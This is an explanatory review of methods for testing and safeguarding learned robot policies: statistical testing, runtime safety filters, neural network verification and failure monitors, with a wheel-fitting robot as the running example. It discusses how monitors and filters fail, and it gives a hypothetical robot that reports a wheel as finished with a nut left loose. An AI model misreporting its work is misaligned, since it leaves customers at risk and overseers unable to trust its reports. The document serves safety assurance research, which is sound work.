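If the new policy is no better, X does not grow on average, and its chance of ever reaching 20 is at most 1 in 20. With ξ fixed at 0.5, each pair in which only the new policy succeeds multiplies X by 1.5, and each pair in which only the old one succeeds halves it. Eight wins for the new policy without a loss would raise X above 20, which is enough to conclude that the new policy is better.

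Graded scores speed this up because they also distinguish between policies when both fail. Snyder and colleagues reanalysed a study that compared a pretrained policy with policies trained from scratch on single tasks. Each trial had six to eight possible levels of partial credit.

| Trials needed | Simulation | Real robot |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed plan | 2,000 | 500 |
| STEP, success or failure only | 1,280 | 376 |
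| N-SCORE, graded scores | 598 | 286 |

STEP comes from an earlier paper in the same line of work, *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (2025). It is close to the best possible test when each trial can only succeed or fail. N-SCORE needed 70% fewer trials in simulation and 43% fewer on the real robot. An older sequential method did slightly better on the real robot, with 260 trials, so the graded scores seem to matter more than the choice of test.

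None of this supports a safety claim. A policy that fails once in 20 attempts can beat one that fails once in five and still be far from meeting the wheel limit. Graded scores can even lead a developer to keep the more dangerous version of a robot. A version that tightens four of five nuts and reports the wheel as finished might score 0.8, while one that recognises a problem at once and calls a mechanic scores 0.

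When a garage tests a single policy, stopping early helps only in rejecting it. A robot that gets one wheel in 100 wrong will typically make enough errors within a few hundred refits for the tester to reject it. Nobody can accept a robot before the 29,956th error-free refit, because a robot with an error rate exactly at the limit would get through any shorter run without an error more than 5% of the time. Snyder and colleagues also stress that their guarantee depends on independent trials under the same conditions, so a sequential test on unrepresentative cars gives a wrong answer sooner.

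### Correcting many simulated trials with a few real ones

Badithela and colleagues do bound the performance of a single policy. Their method, SureSim, uses a simulator for most of the trials and a smaller set of real trials to correct the simulator's errors. The tester draws a large number of situations at random, simulates all of them, and also runs a random selection on the robot. If fᵢ is the simulated score in situation i and Yᵢ the real one, the estimate from n real trials and N additional simulations is

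$$\hat\mu = \frac{1}{n+N}\sum_{i=1}^{n+N} f_i \;+\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(Y_i - f_i)$$

Suppose the robot averages 90% in simulation. In the 60 situations that the tester also ran for real, the robot scored 80%, compared with 88% in simulation. The simulator overestimated the score by 8 points, so the corrected estimate is 82%. A confidence interval around this figure allows for chance in both averages.

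The experiments used a robot arm, about 120 real objects (mostly toy kitchen items) and more than 2,000 simulated ones. With 60 paired trials and 700 more simulations, the 90% confidence interval for a policy trained to pick up a tomato narrowed from 18.7 to 16 percentage points. SureSim needed over 25% fewer real trials to get an interval that narrow than real trials alone would have required. For π0, trained further on seven objects, it needed over 20% fewer.

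The saving depends on how well each simulated trial predicts the matching real trial. For the tomato policy, the correlation between them was 0.72. When the researchers dropped the hardest starting position from the π0 test, both the correlation and the saving fell to about zero. A poor simulator therefore wastes effort but does not make the interval wrong. Testing under the wrong conditions does, because the interval covers only performance on objects like those 120, not in a kitchen full of wet glassware.

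SureSim can't help much with the wheel limit. If the simulator leaves out corrosion and so never produces a loose nut, testers can find every such error only through the real trials. Even with a perfect simulator, they would have to show that it agrees with reality to within 1 in 10,000. Only paired trials can show that, and it takes about 29,956 of them without a disagreement.

### Testing in a generated world

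Building a conventional simulator takes months of work on shapes, materials and lighting. In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025), Choromanski, Devin and colleagues at Google DeepMind replace the conventional simulator with a video generator trained further on recordings of robots. The generator receives the current view from four cameras and the robot's planned movements, and predicts the cameras' next images. The policy responds to those images with new movements, and the loop continues for eight seconds. People then judge from the video whether the robot succeeded.

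The team checked the predictions against more than 1,600 real trials of eight policy versions on five tasks. The simulator ranked the versions accurately, but the success rates it predicted were too low. It also predicted which changes would hurt the best policy most: new objects hurt it more than a new background, and extra toys on the table hurt it least. A developer can use such rankings to decide which version to test on a real robot. Because the predicted rates are inaccurate, they cannot bound the failure rate, although a tester could in principle correct them with paired real trials, as in SureSim.

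The generated world is more useful for finding dangerous behaviour. Choromanski and colleagues used an image editor to add hazards to ordinary scenes, then let the policy act. When told to grab a red block quickly, the robot touched a person's hand on the way. When told to close a laptop, it did so with scissors lying inside. The team reproduced both behaviours on a real robot, using props. One such video is enough to show that a policy needs work, and making it puts nobody at risk. Even a thousand harmless videos would prove little, though, because they include only the hazards that the testers and their language model thought to add.

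The generator also simulates contact between small objects poorly, and sometimes an object appears out of nowhere. Both are serious weaknesses for a task that consists of turning nuts. More fundamentally, a video doesn't show torque, so neither a person nor a program could score the trial.

### Searching for rare failures and reweighting them

If errors occur mainly on rusty studs and only 1% of cars have them, most random trials reveal nothing new. A tester can deliberately choose more rusty cars and then correct for having done so. This is importance sampling. Dietrich and colleagues combine it with a search for the conditions that cause failures:

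1. A statistical model guesses where failures begin, and the tester runs new simulations mostly near that boundary, where the guess is least certain.
2. The tester encloses the suspicious region and draws a share α of the trials from it. The remaining trials come from ordinary conditions, in case the search has missed something.
3. Each failure receives a weight that reflects how common its conditions are in real use.

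The estimated failure rate is

$$\hat p = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} w(\theta_i)\,\ell(\theta_i), \qquad w(\theta)=\frac{\mu_n(\theta)}{\mu_p(\theta)}$$

Here θᵢ stands for the conditions of trial i, and ℓ is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. The weight w divides the probability of those conditions in normal use, μ_n, by their probability in the test, μ_p. For example, a tester draws half of 1,000 refits from rusty cars and half from ordinary traffic, which itself includes a few rusty ones:

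| | Rusty studs | Clean studs |
|---|---|---|
| Share of real work | 1% | 99% |
| Share of the test | 50.5% | 49.5% |
| Weight | 0.0198 | 2 |
| Refits in the test | 505 | 495 |
| Errors | 10 | 0 |

The raw error rate is 1 in 100. The weighted estimate is 10 × 0.0198 / 1,000, or about 1 in 5,000. A random sample of 1,000 cars would have included about ten rusty ones and most likely no errors.

An estimate is not yet a bound. Dietrich and colleagues prove that, with confidence 1 − β, the true failure rate is at most

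$$\hat p + \sqrt{\frac{2\hat V\ln(2/\beta)}{N}} + \frac{7\ln(2/\beta)}{3(N-1)}\cdot\frac{1}{1-\alpha}$$

where V̂ is the variance of the weighted results. At 95% confidence, the bound for this example is about 1 in 57, nearly all of it from the last term. To bring that term alone below 1 in 10,000, the tester would need more than 170,000 refits, or at least 86,000 even with a very small α. If the robot is good enough to pass, 29,956 random refits without an error are cheaper. The clean cars are the obstacle: they make up 99% of the work, and no amount of testing on rusty ones shows how the robot does on them.

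The method is useful when trials take little effort to run and failures are not extremely rare, which usually means in simulation. Dietrich and colleagues tried it on a simulated drone that left its permitted height range in about 1.37% of flights. From a million simulated flights, their method gave an upper bound of 1.38%, while ordinary random sampling gave 1.43%. For a simulated car braking behind another, the bound also approached the true failure rate faster than with random sampling. That rate was 0.845%, about 85 times the wheel limit.

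DNV, the assurance company that employs one of the researchers, says in *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI* that such a bound depends on the simulator reflecting the real system well enough and on the assumed operating conditions being right. A million simulated refits bound only the failure rate inside the simulator. If the simulated threads never corrode, the bound leaves out the errors that corrosion causes.

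Mistakes about the operating conditions are easier to correct. If 5% of cars have rusty studs in winter instead of 1%, the tester can recalculate the estimate in the example without new trials, and it rises to about 1 in 1,000. But the tester has to know how common each condition is. A garage could work this out from its own job records. For a household robot that accepts any instruction, nobody knows how often owners will ask for each task, or in what kind of room, so the tester can't calculate the weights.

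## Which dangerous actions can be ruled out without trusting the learned policy?

Testing shows how often a robot fails. For some dangerous movements, engineers can also add a component that blocks the movement whatever the policy proposes, such as the scanner and relay that can guard a VLA-controlled arm. They can assess this component without understanding the policy, but it can act only on what its sensors measure.

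### A simple controller that overrules a complex one

F-16 fighters have an Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System that takes over from the pilot and performs a preset roll and pull if the aircraft is about to hit the ground. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) uses this system to illustrate the Simplex architecture, a common form of runtime assurance (enforcing safety limits while a system operates). In a Simplex design, a complex, unverified controller does the normal work, and a simple, verified controller takes over when necessary. The complex controller can be a pilot or a neural network.

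Suppose a VLA is moving a wrench to the next wheel nut when a mechanic leans into its path. The system repeats these steps many times a second:

1. The policy proposes a command, such as moving towards the nut at 0.5 metres per second.
2. A monitor takes the positions of the arm and the mechanic from sensors and predicts where the arm will be one time step later.
3. The decision logic checks whether that predicted state is in the safe set.
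4. If it is, the command goes to the motors unchanged.
5. If it isn't, the motors receive the backup controller's command instead, such as braking and holding still.
6. The policy proposes its next command from new images. It may propose the same movement again, in which case the arm stays where it is until the mechanic leaves or someone intervenes.

*A Universal Framework for Generalized Run Time Assurance with JAX Automatic Differentiation* (2022) writes the switch as

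$$u_{\text{act}}(x)=\begin{cases}u_{\text{des}}(x) & \text{if } \phi(x,u_{\text{des}})\in \mathcal{C}_S\\ u_{b}(x) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Here x is the current state, u_des the policy's command, u_b the backup command, φ the predicted next state and C_S the safe set.

The safe set has to exclude states where it is too late for the backup to work. An arm moving at 1 metre per second that can brake at 5 metres per second squared needs 10 centimetres to stop. If it is 5 centimetres from the mechanic at that speed, its state is already unsafe, even though it hasn't touched anyone.

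The original Simplex architecture requires engineers to verify the backup controller in advance. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi et al., 2021) shows that checks during operation can replace this verification, so even the backup can be a neural network. In one case study, the architecture provably prevented collisions in groups of F-16s, although their neural network controllers occasionally issued unsafe commands.

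Jäger, Friedrich and Seyffer (2026) point out in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* that a Simplex system can let the complex controller operate only in states from which the backup is proven to work. If engineers can prove that the brakes work from only a small range of states, the backup will often take over unnecessarily. A safety filter that adjusts commands avoids these abrupt takeovers, but it has to solve an optimisation problem at every step and can make the commands chatter (flip rapidly back and forth).

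### The control barrier function

The most common filter of this kind for VLAs uses a control barrier function. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *VLSA*, set it out in three parts. The first is a function h(x) that is positive when the robot is safe and zero at the limit, which defines the safe set:

$$\mathcal{C}=\{x \mid h(x)\ge 0\}$$

The second is a condition on how fast h may fall. The closer the robot is to the limit, the more slowly it may approach:

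$$\dot h(x)\ge -\alpha(h(x))$$

The function α is zero at the limit and increases with h, so at the limit itself h may not fall at all. A robot that starts in the safe set and always meets this condition never leaves it. The third part chooses the command closest to the policy's proposal that meets the condition:

$$u_{\text{safe}}=\arg\min_u \|u-u_{\text{vla}}\|^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \dot h(x)\ge-\alpha(h(x))$$

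In one dimension, anyone can do this calculation by hand. Let d be the distance in metres between the gripper and the mechanic, and suppose the gripper must stay at least 0.3 metres away. Then h = d − 0.3. If the mechanic stands still and the arm approaches at speed u, h falls at speed u. With α(h) = 2h, the condition becomes

$$u\le 2(d-0.3)$$

and the smallest correction is to use either the proposed speed or this limit, whichever is lower. If the mechanic also walks towards the arm at 0.4 metres per second, the limit drops by 0.4. The table shows the filter's output when the policy keeps proposing 0.5 metres per second:

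| Distance | Speed allowed, mechanic standing still | Speed allowed, mechanic approaching |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 m | 0.5 m/s (unchanged) | 0.5 m/s (unchanged) |
| 0.55 m | 0.5 m/s (unchanged) | 0.1 m/s |
| 0.40 m | 0.2 m/s | −0.2 m/s (the arm backs away) |
| 0.30 m | 0 | −0.4 m/s (the arm backs away) |

The arm would still stop at 0.3 metres even if the policy proposed a speed of 5 metres per second or random numbers. This guarantee holds only if the sensors measure the distance correctly, the arm reaches the commanded speed almost at once, and it has room to back away.

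The filter must also run often enough to slow the arm in time. Hu and colleagues use α(h) = 10h, which lets the arm keep moving at 0.5 metres per second until it is 5 centimetres from the limit. That is reasonable because their filter corrects the arm 20 times a second. If the filter ran only once every 0.5 seconds, as often as π0.7 may compute a new plan, an arm 40 centimetres from the mechanic would travel 25 centimetres before the next correction, leaving it 15 centimetres away.

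### Tests on generalist policies

Tölle, Gruner and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safe Robot Foundation Models Using Inductive Biases*, attached a safety layer called ATACOM to two existing policies, π0 and Octo, without retraining them for safety. The layer computes

$$a_{\text{safe}}=a_{\text{drift}}(s)+a_{\text{err}}(s)+B(s)\,a_{\text{policy}}$$

The matrix B(s) reshapes the policy's action so that it follows the boundary of the safe region instead of crossing it. The first term compensates for changes in the limits that the action does not cause, and the second steers the robot back if a disturbance has pushed it over a limit. The policy ran at 15 actions a second and the layer at 60.

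In three tasks with increasing numbers of obstacles, π0 used a real arm to put fruit and balls in a box. Without the layer, it often hit the table or knocked obstacles over, even in some runs where it completed the task. With the layer, every run was safe. The success rate rose in the easiest task because the arm no longer hit the table while grasping, but it fell in the hardest task. The average time per successful run increased from 23 to 25 seconds.

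Octo played air hockey in simulation, with 500 episodes for each stage of its training. Although it had learned only from safe examples, it broke the limits without the layer. In an earlier version of the experiment, *Towards Safe Robot Foundation Models* (2025), the violations increased with more training. There were no violations with the layer.

These results show what a filter can do with good information, because the researchers drew the boxes around the obstacles themselves. Nobody in a garage will do that before the robot works on each wheel.

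Hu and colleagues automated this step in a system called AEGIS. A vision-language model identifies the most dangerous obstacle in the picture, a detector locates it, and the software fits an ellipsoid around its points from the depth cameras. A control barrier function then keeps a second ellipsoid, around the robot's hand, away from the first. The filter takes 0.356 milliseconds per step. The researchers tested AEGIS with π0.5 on SafeLIBERO, running 50 episodes in each of 32 simulated scenes with obstacles near the target or in the way. In *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards*, Agarwal (2026) repeated the test using a different model to identify the obstacles, added moving obstacles, and compared AEGIS with a filter that also guards the wrist and forearm.

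| Share of simulated runs with a collision | No filter | AEGIS | Agarwal's filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Still obstacles, Hu and colleagues | 82.9% | 31.1% | not tested |
| Still obstacles, Agarwal | 83.4% | 30.8% | 27.0% |
| Moving obstacles, Agarwal | 65.6% | 35.7% | 27.3% |

The first two rows agree closely, which makes the improvement credible. Some of the remaining collisions are trivial, because Agarwal counts any obstacle displacement of more than 1 millimetre as a collision. Counting only runs with recorded contact between robot and obstacle gives rates of 53.9%, 23.6% and 13.2% in the last row. On a physical arm, Agarwal's filter reduced the runs in which the arm touched the obstacle from 11 of 16 to 3 of 16, but completed placements fell from 13 to 11.

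A rate of 13% is still surprising for a method with a proof that it prevents collisions, but AEGIS's proof assumes that the system identifies the right obstacle and that the ellipsoids fully enclose both the obstacle and the hand. Hu and colleagues attribute the remaining collisions mainly to perception and partly to the rest of the arm, which their filter does not guard. Agarwal's results suggest that better perception would help less than this explanation implies. In one test with a moving obstacle, exact knowledge of the obstacle's shape and motion reduced collisions only from 22.4% to 18.4%.

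Agarwal's filter also leaves the elbow and upper arm unguarded and only approximates how the guarded parts move. When it finds no command that meets all the conditions, it executes the policy's original command and logs the event. A garage should not accept that design; a Simplex backup would brake instead.

Perception errors can also be systematic. In 6 of 624 runs, the naming model produced the same plausible but wrong phrase, and the filter guarded the wrong object. Filters that learn their limits from images and text are further from being reliable. In *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026), a single learned filter for several kinds of instruction allowed collisions in 46% and 72% of 50 scenes on two tasks.

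Filters can also disrupt the policy. When AEGIS lifts the arm over an obstacle, the arm may reach a height that was rare in the policy's training data and cause the policy to behave erratically. On the longest tasks with full freedom of movement, the success rate fell from 54.3% to 46.3%, although it rose on average over all tasks. *Intervention-Robust VLA* (2026) addresses this by collecting more diverse demonstrations, so that the policy can recover after a filter moves the arm off its usual path.

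### What mathematical verification can prove

A filter leaves the policy as it is and corrects its output. Verification of a neural network instead tries to prove that the network never produces a forbidden output for any input in a stated range. Corsi, Kim and Fox (2026), in *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety*, state the problem as a search for a counterexample:

$$\exists x:\; P(x)\wedge Q(N(x))$$

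P describes the inputs of interest, such as "the laser scanner measures an obstacle just ahead", N is the network, and Q describes the forbidden output, such as "drive forward". If a solver proves that no input x satisfying P makes N produce the forbidden output, the network will not make that error anywhere in the input range, including on inputs that tests would miss.

Verifying a neural network is NP-complete, which means that no known method solves every case efficiently, and existing tools can handle only small networks. Corsi and colleagues therefore split the policy in two. A large model interprets the pictures and the instruction and outputs a short list of numbers, each between −1 and 1. A small network combines these with readings from simple sensors and chooses the movement. The researchers verify only the small network, but their proof must cover every list of numbers that the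 large model could send, so it holds even if the large model hallucinates.

The small network has two layers of 32 units and chooses between turning left, turning right and driving forward. In the version that uses SmolVLA, an existing VLA, the network has about 2,000 parameters, compared with 5 billion in π0.7. The verification tool divides the possible inputs into a region where it can certify the network and a remainder where a conventional shield checks each action.

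| Simulated task | Inputs certified | Violations without shield | Violations with shield | Success without → with shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving in a flat arena | 99.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 100.0% → 100.0% |
| Indoor driving, custom model | 78.9% | 1.3% | 0.0% | 73.1% → 71.3% |
| Indoor driving, SmolVLA | 91.2% | 2.7% | 0.0% | 80.1% → 68.2% |
| Outdoor walking | 82.7% | 1.6% | 0.0% | 89.6% → 87.2% |

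"Certified" is a slightly weaker claim here than in the formula above, because the tool works by sampling. The target is 99.99% confidence that at most 0.5% of the certified region is unsafe. The percentages also measure shares of the robot's possible inputs, not of its operating time. A robot that often works close to obstacles could spend most of its day in the uncertified region.

On a real wheeled robot, the shielded system had no collisions in 18 runs, while 27.8% of runs without the shield ended in one. Eighteen runs without a collision rule out only collision rates above about 15%, so most of the confidence has to come from the proof. That proof covers only the network, not the robot's surroundings. If the laser passes through a glass door, the readings will show a clear path, and the robot may drive into the glass even though the network processed those readings correctly.

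The gap in size may matter less than it seems, because only the last decision has to pass through the small network. The range of movements is a bigger obstacle. Controlling two arms and a wrench is far harder than choosing between three ways to drive, and nobody has shown that such a small network could do it well.

### Guardrails outside the policy or safety inside it

Kim and colleagues argue that robots in open-ended surroundings need separate safety modules that the policy cannot bypass, one to screen plans and another to limit movements. They argue that even a well-trained policy will sometimes meet a hazard unlike anything in its training, and that without these modules nothing would stop its mistake from reaching the motors. Training is also unlikely to prepare the policy for the worst accidents, because real recordings rarely contain them.

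Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SafeVLA*, take the other approach and train safety into the policy. They deliberately provoke a wide range of unsafe behaviour and then train the model to avoid it, which is a good answer to the point about missing accidents. The method treats the task as a constrained decision problem:

$$\max_\theta J_R(\theta)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_C(\theta)\le b$$

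J_R is the expected reward for doing the task, J_C is the expected total cost of safety violations, and b is the cost the designer will accept. *SafeVLA* reduced the cost of violations by 83.58% on tasks in which a robot moves around and handles objects, and task performance rose by 3.85%. Zhang and colleagues also report that the safe behaviour carries over to conditions that differ from those in training.

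Advocates of guardrails can reply that about a sixth of the safety cost remains. The constraint applies to an average, so a policy can satisfy it and still, on rare occasions, hit someone hard. *ShieldVLA* (2026), itself a training method, also argues that earlier methods' penalties on expected cost often leave some violations or make the robot too cautious. It trains the policy to pursue the task in safe regions and to recover when close to danger, which lowered the safety cost by 57% on average over five benchmarks.

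The best argument for training is that a filter checks only the next moment. *SafeDojo* (2026) points out that interventions during operation do not optimise the policy for safety over a long task. A filter can stop an arm that has become stuck deep in a wheel arch, but a trained policy could have approached from the other side. Training can also address hazards that depend on meaning. In HazardArena's physical test, training on refusal examples nearly eliminated dangerous acts that no limit on distance or force would have detected.

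Kim and colleagues would handle some of these hazards by changing the distance that the filter enforces. In their example, a robot is carrying a hot pan when a child walks into its path. A fixed rule against hot objects near children would make the robot freeze with the pan in its hand. Instead, the module that recognises the danger would pass the filter a larger minimum distance, 1.0 metre rather than 0.3, so that the robot slows down and goes around the child. In the one-dimensional example, h would change from d − 0.3 to d − 1.0.

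But something still has to recognise that the pan is hot, usually another large model. Kim and colleagues concede that such a model may share training data with the policy and fail in the same situations. Their case is therefore convincing for limits on distance, speed and force, where the guardrail can be simple and an assessor can assign its hardware a performance level. It is much weaker for hazards like the hot pan, which can only be recognised by understanding the scene, because the guardrail is then a second learned system that needs its own assurance. A garage should use both training, to make dangerous proposals rare, and a guardrail, to stop those that remain.

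### Limits on force and torque, and the skipped nut

Agarwal's filter applies only to objects that the robot should not touch. A robot that fits wheels has to press on them, so engineers have to limit its force on the wheels instead of its distance from them.

Hardware can limit a robot's force without any prediction. An electric motor's torque rises with its current, so a circuit that cuts the current above a set value limits the torque at the joint, whatever the software commands. If the limit at the shoulder is 40 newton-metres, the shoulder can push with at most 50 newtons at a reach of 0.8 metres and 100 newtons at 0.4 metres. The designer therefore has to set the limit for the shortest reach at which the arm could hit someone.

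This protection can conflict with the job. Suppose the specified torque for a wheel nut is 120 newton-metres. With a wrench 0.4 metres long, the arm would have to pull with 300 newtons, far more than that shoulder allows. One solution is a powered wrench that braces itself against the wheel, so the arm only has to hold it in place. A clutch in the wrench can slip at 120 newton-metres to prevent the robot from overtightening the nut and damaging the stud.

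Neither limit prevents a loose nut. In the language of barrier functions, the clutch enforces h = 120 − τ ≥ 0, where τ is the torque on the nut:

| Nut | Torque τ | Safety margin h |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly tightened | 120 N·m | 0 |
| Tightened halfway | 60 N·m | 60 |
| Skipped | 0 | 120 |

The skipped nut is the safest of the three by this measure. Filters and clutches only stop a robot from doing too much, so they don't prevent it from leaving a nut loose. Reversing the condition to require at least 120 newton-metres doesn't help while the robot is working, because every nut starts at zero and no single movement breaks the rule. The rule is broken only when the car leaves with a nut still below 120 newton-metres.

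Engineers can, however, block the step that releases the car. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that runtime assurance has mostly dealt with problems such as collision avoidance, and instead checks whether a high-level command still allows a vehicle to complete its mission, including passing every checkpoint. In a garage, the nuts would be the checkpoints, and the lift would stay up until the wrench had recorded full torque on all five. This doesn't require trust in the policy, but the wrench must record its position as well as the torque. Otherwise, a robot that tightened one nut twice and skipped another would produce five good readings. Even then, a rusty thread could leave the wheel under-clamped at full torque.

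A filter has even less to act on in inspection, because a false report crosses no limit on distance, speed or force. A filter that keeps a drone from hitting a bridge girder can make a missed crack more likely, because it also keeps the camera farther from the weld. Whoever sets the drone's minimum distance has to know the smallest crack the camera must be able to show.

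## Can errors be caught before they cause harm?

A garage that uses a robot to fit wheels has two chances to catch a loose nut before the car leaves. A runtime monitor can raise an alarm while the robot is working if failure looks likely, and a person or a separate device can measure how tight the nuts are afterward. Most research on catching learned robots' errors concerns the monitor, but measuring the nuts protects better against a latent defect.

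### Reading failure from inside the policy

Gu, Ju and colleagues (2025), in *SAFE*, found that the numbers inside a VLA differ between runs that are going well and runs that are failing. In some models, failing runs look alike even when the tasks have little in common. Their monitor, SAFE, works as follows:

1. Each time the VLA plans a movement, SAFE copies the numbers from its last layer.
2. A small two-layer network g turns them into a score between 0 and 1.
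3. SAFE adds up the scores since the start of the run:

$$s_t=\sum_{\tau=1}^{t}\sigma(g(e_\tau))$$

4. If the total exceeds the threshold for that moment, SAFE raises an alarm, and the robot can stop or a person can take over.

Here e_τ is the list of numbers at step τ, and σ maps the network's output to a value between 0 and 1. The researchers label each training run only as a success or a failure, and training raises the scores of failed runs and lowers those of successful ones. The monitor adds less than a millisecond per step. Some other methods generate several candidate movements and measure how much they differ, which slows a large model down.

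Gu and colleagues tested SAFE on three VLAs in simulation and on one of them, π0-FAST, with a real robot arm. The arm did 13 tasks, such as closing a drawer, putting a lid on a pot and unfolding a cloth, and the team collected 30 successful and 30 failed runs of each. They kept three tasks out of the training data to test whether the monitor could detect failures in new tasks.

### Setting the threshold with conformal prediction

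Conformal prediction uses past cases with known outcomes to set a threshold with a known error rate. Suppose a garage records the monitor's highest score in each of 99 correct refits and will accept false alarms on 5% of correct refits. It sorts the 99 scores from lowest to highest and sets the threshold at the 95th. The next correct refit is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so its chance of landing above the threshold is at most 5%. With n past cases and an accepted false-alarm rate α, the threshold is the score at rank

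$$\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$$

SAFE uses a version in which the threshold changes over the course of a run.

The method's limit on false alarms holds for any scores, even useless ones, but it doesn't limit missed failures. A monitor that produced random numbers would stay within the 5% limit on false alarms and catch only about 5% of the failures. To limit missed failures in the same way, the garage would have to calibrate on 99 badly fitted wheels. If their scores looked like those of good wheels, the resulting threshold would trigger an alarm on almost every car.

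The guarantee also holds only when a new run comes from the same conditions as the calibration runs, so it does not cover new tasks. On three of five benchmarks, SAFE raised more false alarms on unseen tasks than its setting allowed. *SAFECAST* (Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues, 2026) points out that clutter, different lighting or a reworded instruction can also make the threshold unreliable, and therefore adds such variations to the training and calibration runs.

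Even under identical conditions, the 5% false-alarm rate is an average over all the calibration sets the garage might have collected. With one particular set of 99 refits, the true rate has roughly a one in ten chance of exceeding 8%. In *Robots That Ask For Help*, Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023) address this with 400 calibration cases and a stricter setting, so that their guarantee holds with 99% confidence.

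### Detection on unfamiliar tasks

Researchers usually grade these monitors by ROC-AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen failed run gets a higher score than a randomly chosen successful one. A perfect monitor scores 100%, and random guessing scores 50%. *FailureSpot* (Ma, Liu and Zhu, 2026) retested SAFE in simulation under harder conditions, training it on three tasks and holding out seven.

| Test of SAFE | Familiar tasks | Unseen tasks |
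|---|---|---|
| Simulation, average of four benchmarks | 81.4% | 78.0% |
| Real robot arm | 86.8% | 64.2% |
| Retest in simulation with π0 | 78.4% | 67.7% |
| Retest in simulation with π0-FAST | 68.3% | 69.5% |
| Retest in simulation with OpenVLA | 60.4% | 54.5% |

The real-robot result on unseen tasks is the most relevant for a generalist robot, and it is weak. Gu and colleagues suggest that the real tasks were more varied, so the failures on them had less in common. SAFE still outperformed every other method they tried on the arm.

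Ma and colleagues attribute part of the problem to labeling each run as a whole. If a robot works normally for ten seconds and then drops the pot, a failure label for the run also covers those ten seconds, and the monitor learns to raise alarms too early or too late. They therefore had people mark when the failure occurred in some of the runs. Their monitor reached about 82% on unseen tasks with π0 and π0-FAST, but only 50% with OpenVLA.

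Rajaprakash and colleagues used a different measure, the F1 score, which combines the share of failures caught with the share of alarms that are correct. In their test of π0 on a real arm under changed conditions, SAFE scored 0.41 and their improved version scored 0.54. Raising an alarm on every run would have scored 0.73, because more than half of the runs failed. With π0-FAST, the improved version beat the constant alarm, 0.81 to 0.77.

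These monitors also learn to recognise failures that bear little resemblance to a loose nut. Ma and colleagues count a moment as failure when the robot no longer makes meaningful progress, and they found three recurring patterns: repeating a grasp that doesn't work, freezing, and swinging the arm about. A robot that tightens a nut to half the required torque and moves on to the next one does none of these. SAFE's inputs are the policy's internal numbers, so if the policy mistakes a cross-threaded nut for a seated one, the monitor may well receive numbers that look like success.

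### Asking before acting

A robot can avoid some errors by asking what an ambiguous instruction means. In an example from Ren and colleagues, a person tells the robot to put the bowl in the microwave when a metal bowl and a plastic one are on the counter. Their system, KnowNo, has a language model write four possible next steps, adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here", and has the model assign a confidence to each. Conformal prediction sets a confidence threshold that keeps the correct option in, say, 85% of cases, and the system discards the options below it. The robot carries out the remaining option if there is only one, and asks the person to choose if there are several.

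In 50 trials, a robot arm sorted toy food according to preferences a person had only partly stated. Its target success rate was 75%, and it succeeded in 74% of trials, compared with 38% when it never asked for help. But it asked for help in 92% of trials, so this was closer to supervised work than to autonomy. In a kitchen test, the system chose a correct plan 87% of the time but completed the task only 76% of the time. The guarantee that it will meet its target success rate assumes that the robot can carry out any plan it chooses and that the person always answers correctly.

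*When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) describes a system that does not assume the robot can do the task. The system predicts the outcome of each of several candidate movements, describes it in words, and has a vision-language model choose the best one or "none of the above". If several outcomes seem plausible, the robot asks what the person meant. If none is acceptable, it asks the person to take over. Calibration matters because vision-language models tend to accept actions that look plausible but are wrong.

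*INSIGHT* (2025) uses the uncertainty in a VLA's output to decide when the robot should ask for help, and reports that this signal is useful, especially when a model tracks it over time. In Gu and colleagues' tests, simpler uncertainty measures did little better than chance. *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (Jiang, Paris and colleagues, 2026) instead trains the robot on records of which past interventions helped. In simulation and a user study, this method led to fewer unnecessary requests and supported novices better without slowing experts down.

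All of these methods need some sign of doubt. If the work order clearly states the wrong torque for the car, the robot has no reason to ask.

### Missed failures and needless alarms

Lowering a monitor's alarm threshold catches more failures but also produces more false alarms. SAFE reached a ROC-AUC of 64.2% on unseen real tasks and 86.8% on familiar ones. If the monitor's scores for successful and failed runs follow bell curves of equal width, catching 90% of failures would mean raising a false alarm in about 78% of successful runs on the unseen tasks and about 38% on the familiar ones.

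A much better monitor, which catches 90% of errors and raises false alarms on only 5% of correct refits, would perform as follows over 10,000 refits:

| Robot's error rate | Errors caught | Errors missed | False alarms | Share of alarms that are genuine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 900 | 100 | 450 | 67% |
| 1 in 100 | 90 | 10 | 495 | 15% |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 1 | about 0 | 500 | 0.2% |

As the robot improves, nearly every alarm becomes a false one, even though the monitor hasn't changed. After 500 alarms on good wheels, a mechanic will be tempted to dismiss the next one without looking. Sinha and colleagues also warn that a robot that defers to people too readily can overwhelm them. A garage can set a low alarm threshold if checking a wheel takes ten seconds with a torque wrench, but not if a mechanic has to remove the wheel each time.

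### People who watch reliable machines

Having a person watch the robot all day is an unreliable alternative because people are bad at noticing rare errors. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, asked volunteers to find tools in cluttered pictures. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only one picture in a hundred did.

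Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"*, studied people who flew a simulated aircraft while an automatic system monitored its instruments. After about 20 minutes, people whose system was consistently reliable or consistently unreliable noticed its failures much less often than people whose system varied in reliability. But people detected failures very well when supervising the system was their only task.

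That exception gives some support for having a mechanic who only supervises, at least for short periods. But few garage owners will pay for that, and a mechanic who also changes oil in the next bay is distracted, as the pilots were. Giving the mechanic a task, such as measuring each nut and recording the value, is safer than asking them to stay attentive. The garage can also plant a loose nut now and then, which keeps faults from becoming too rare and shows how many the mechanic misses.

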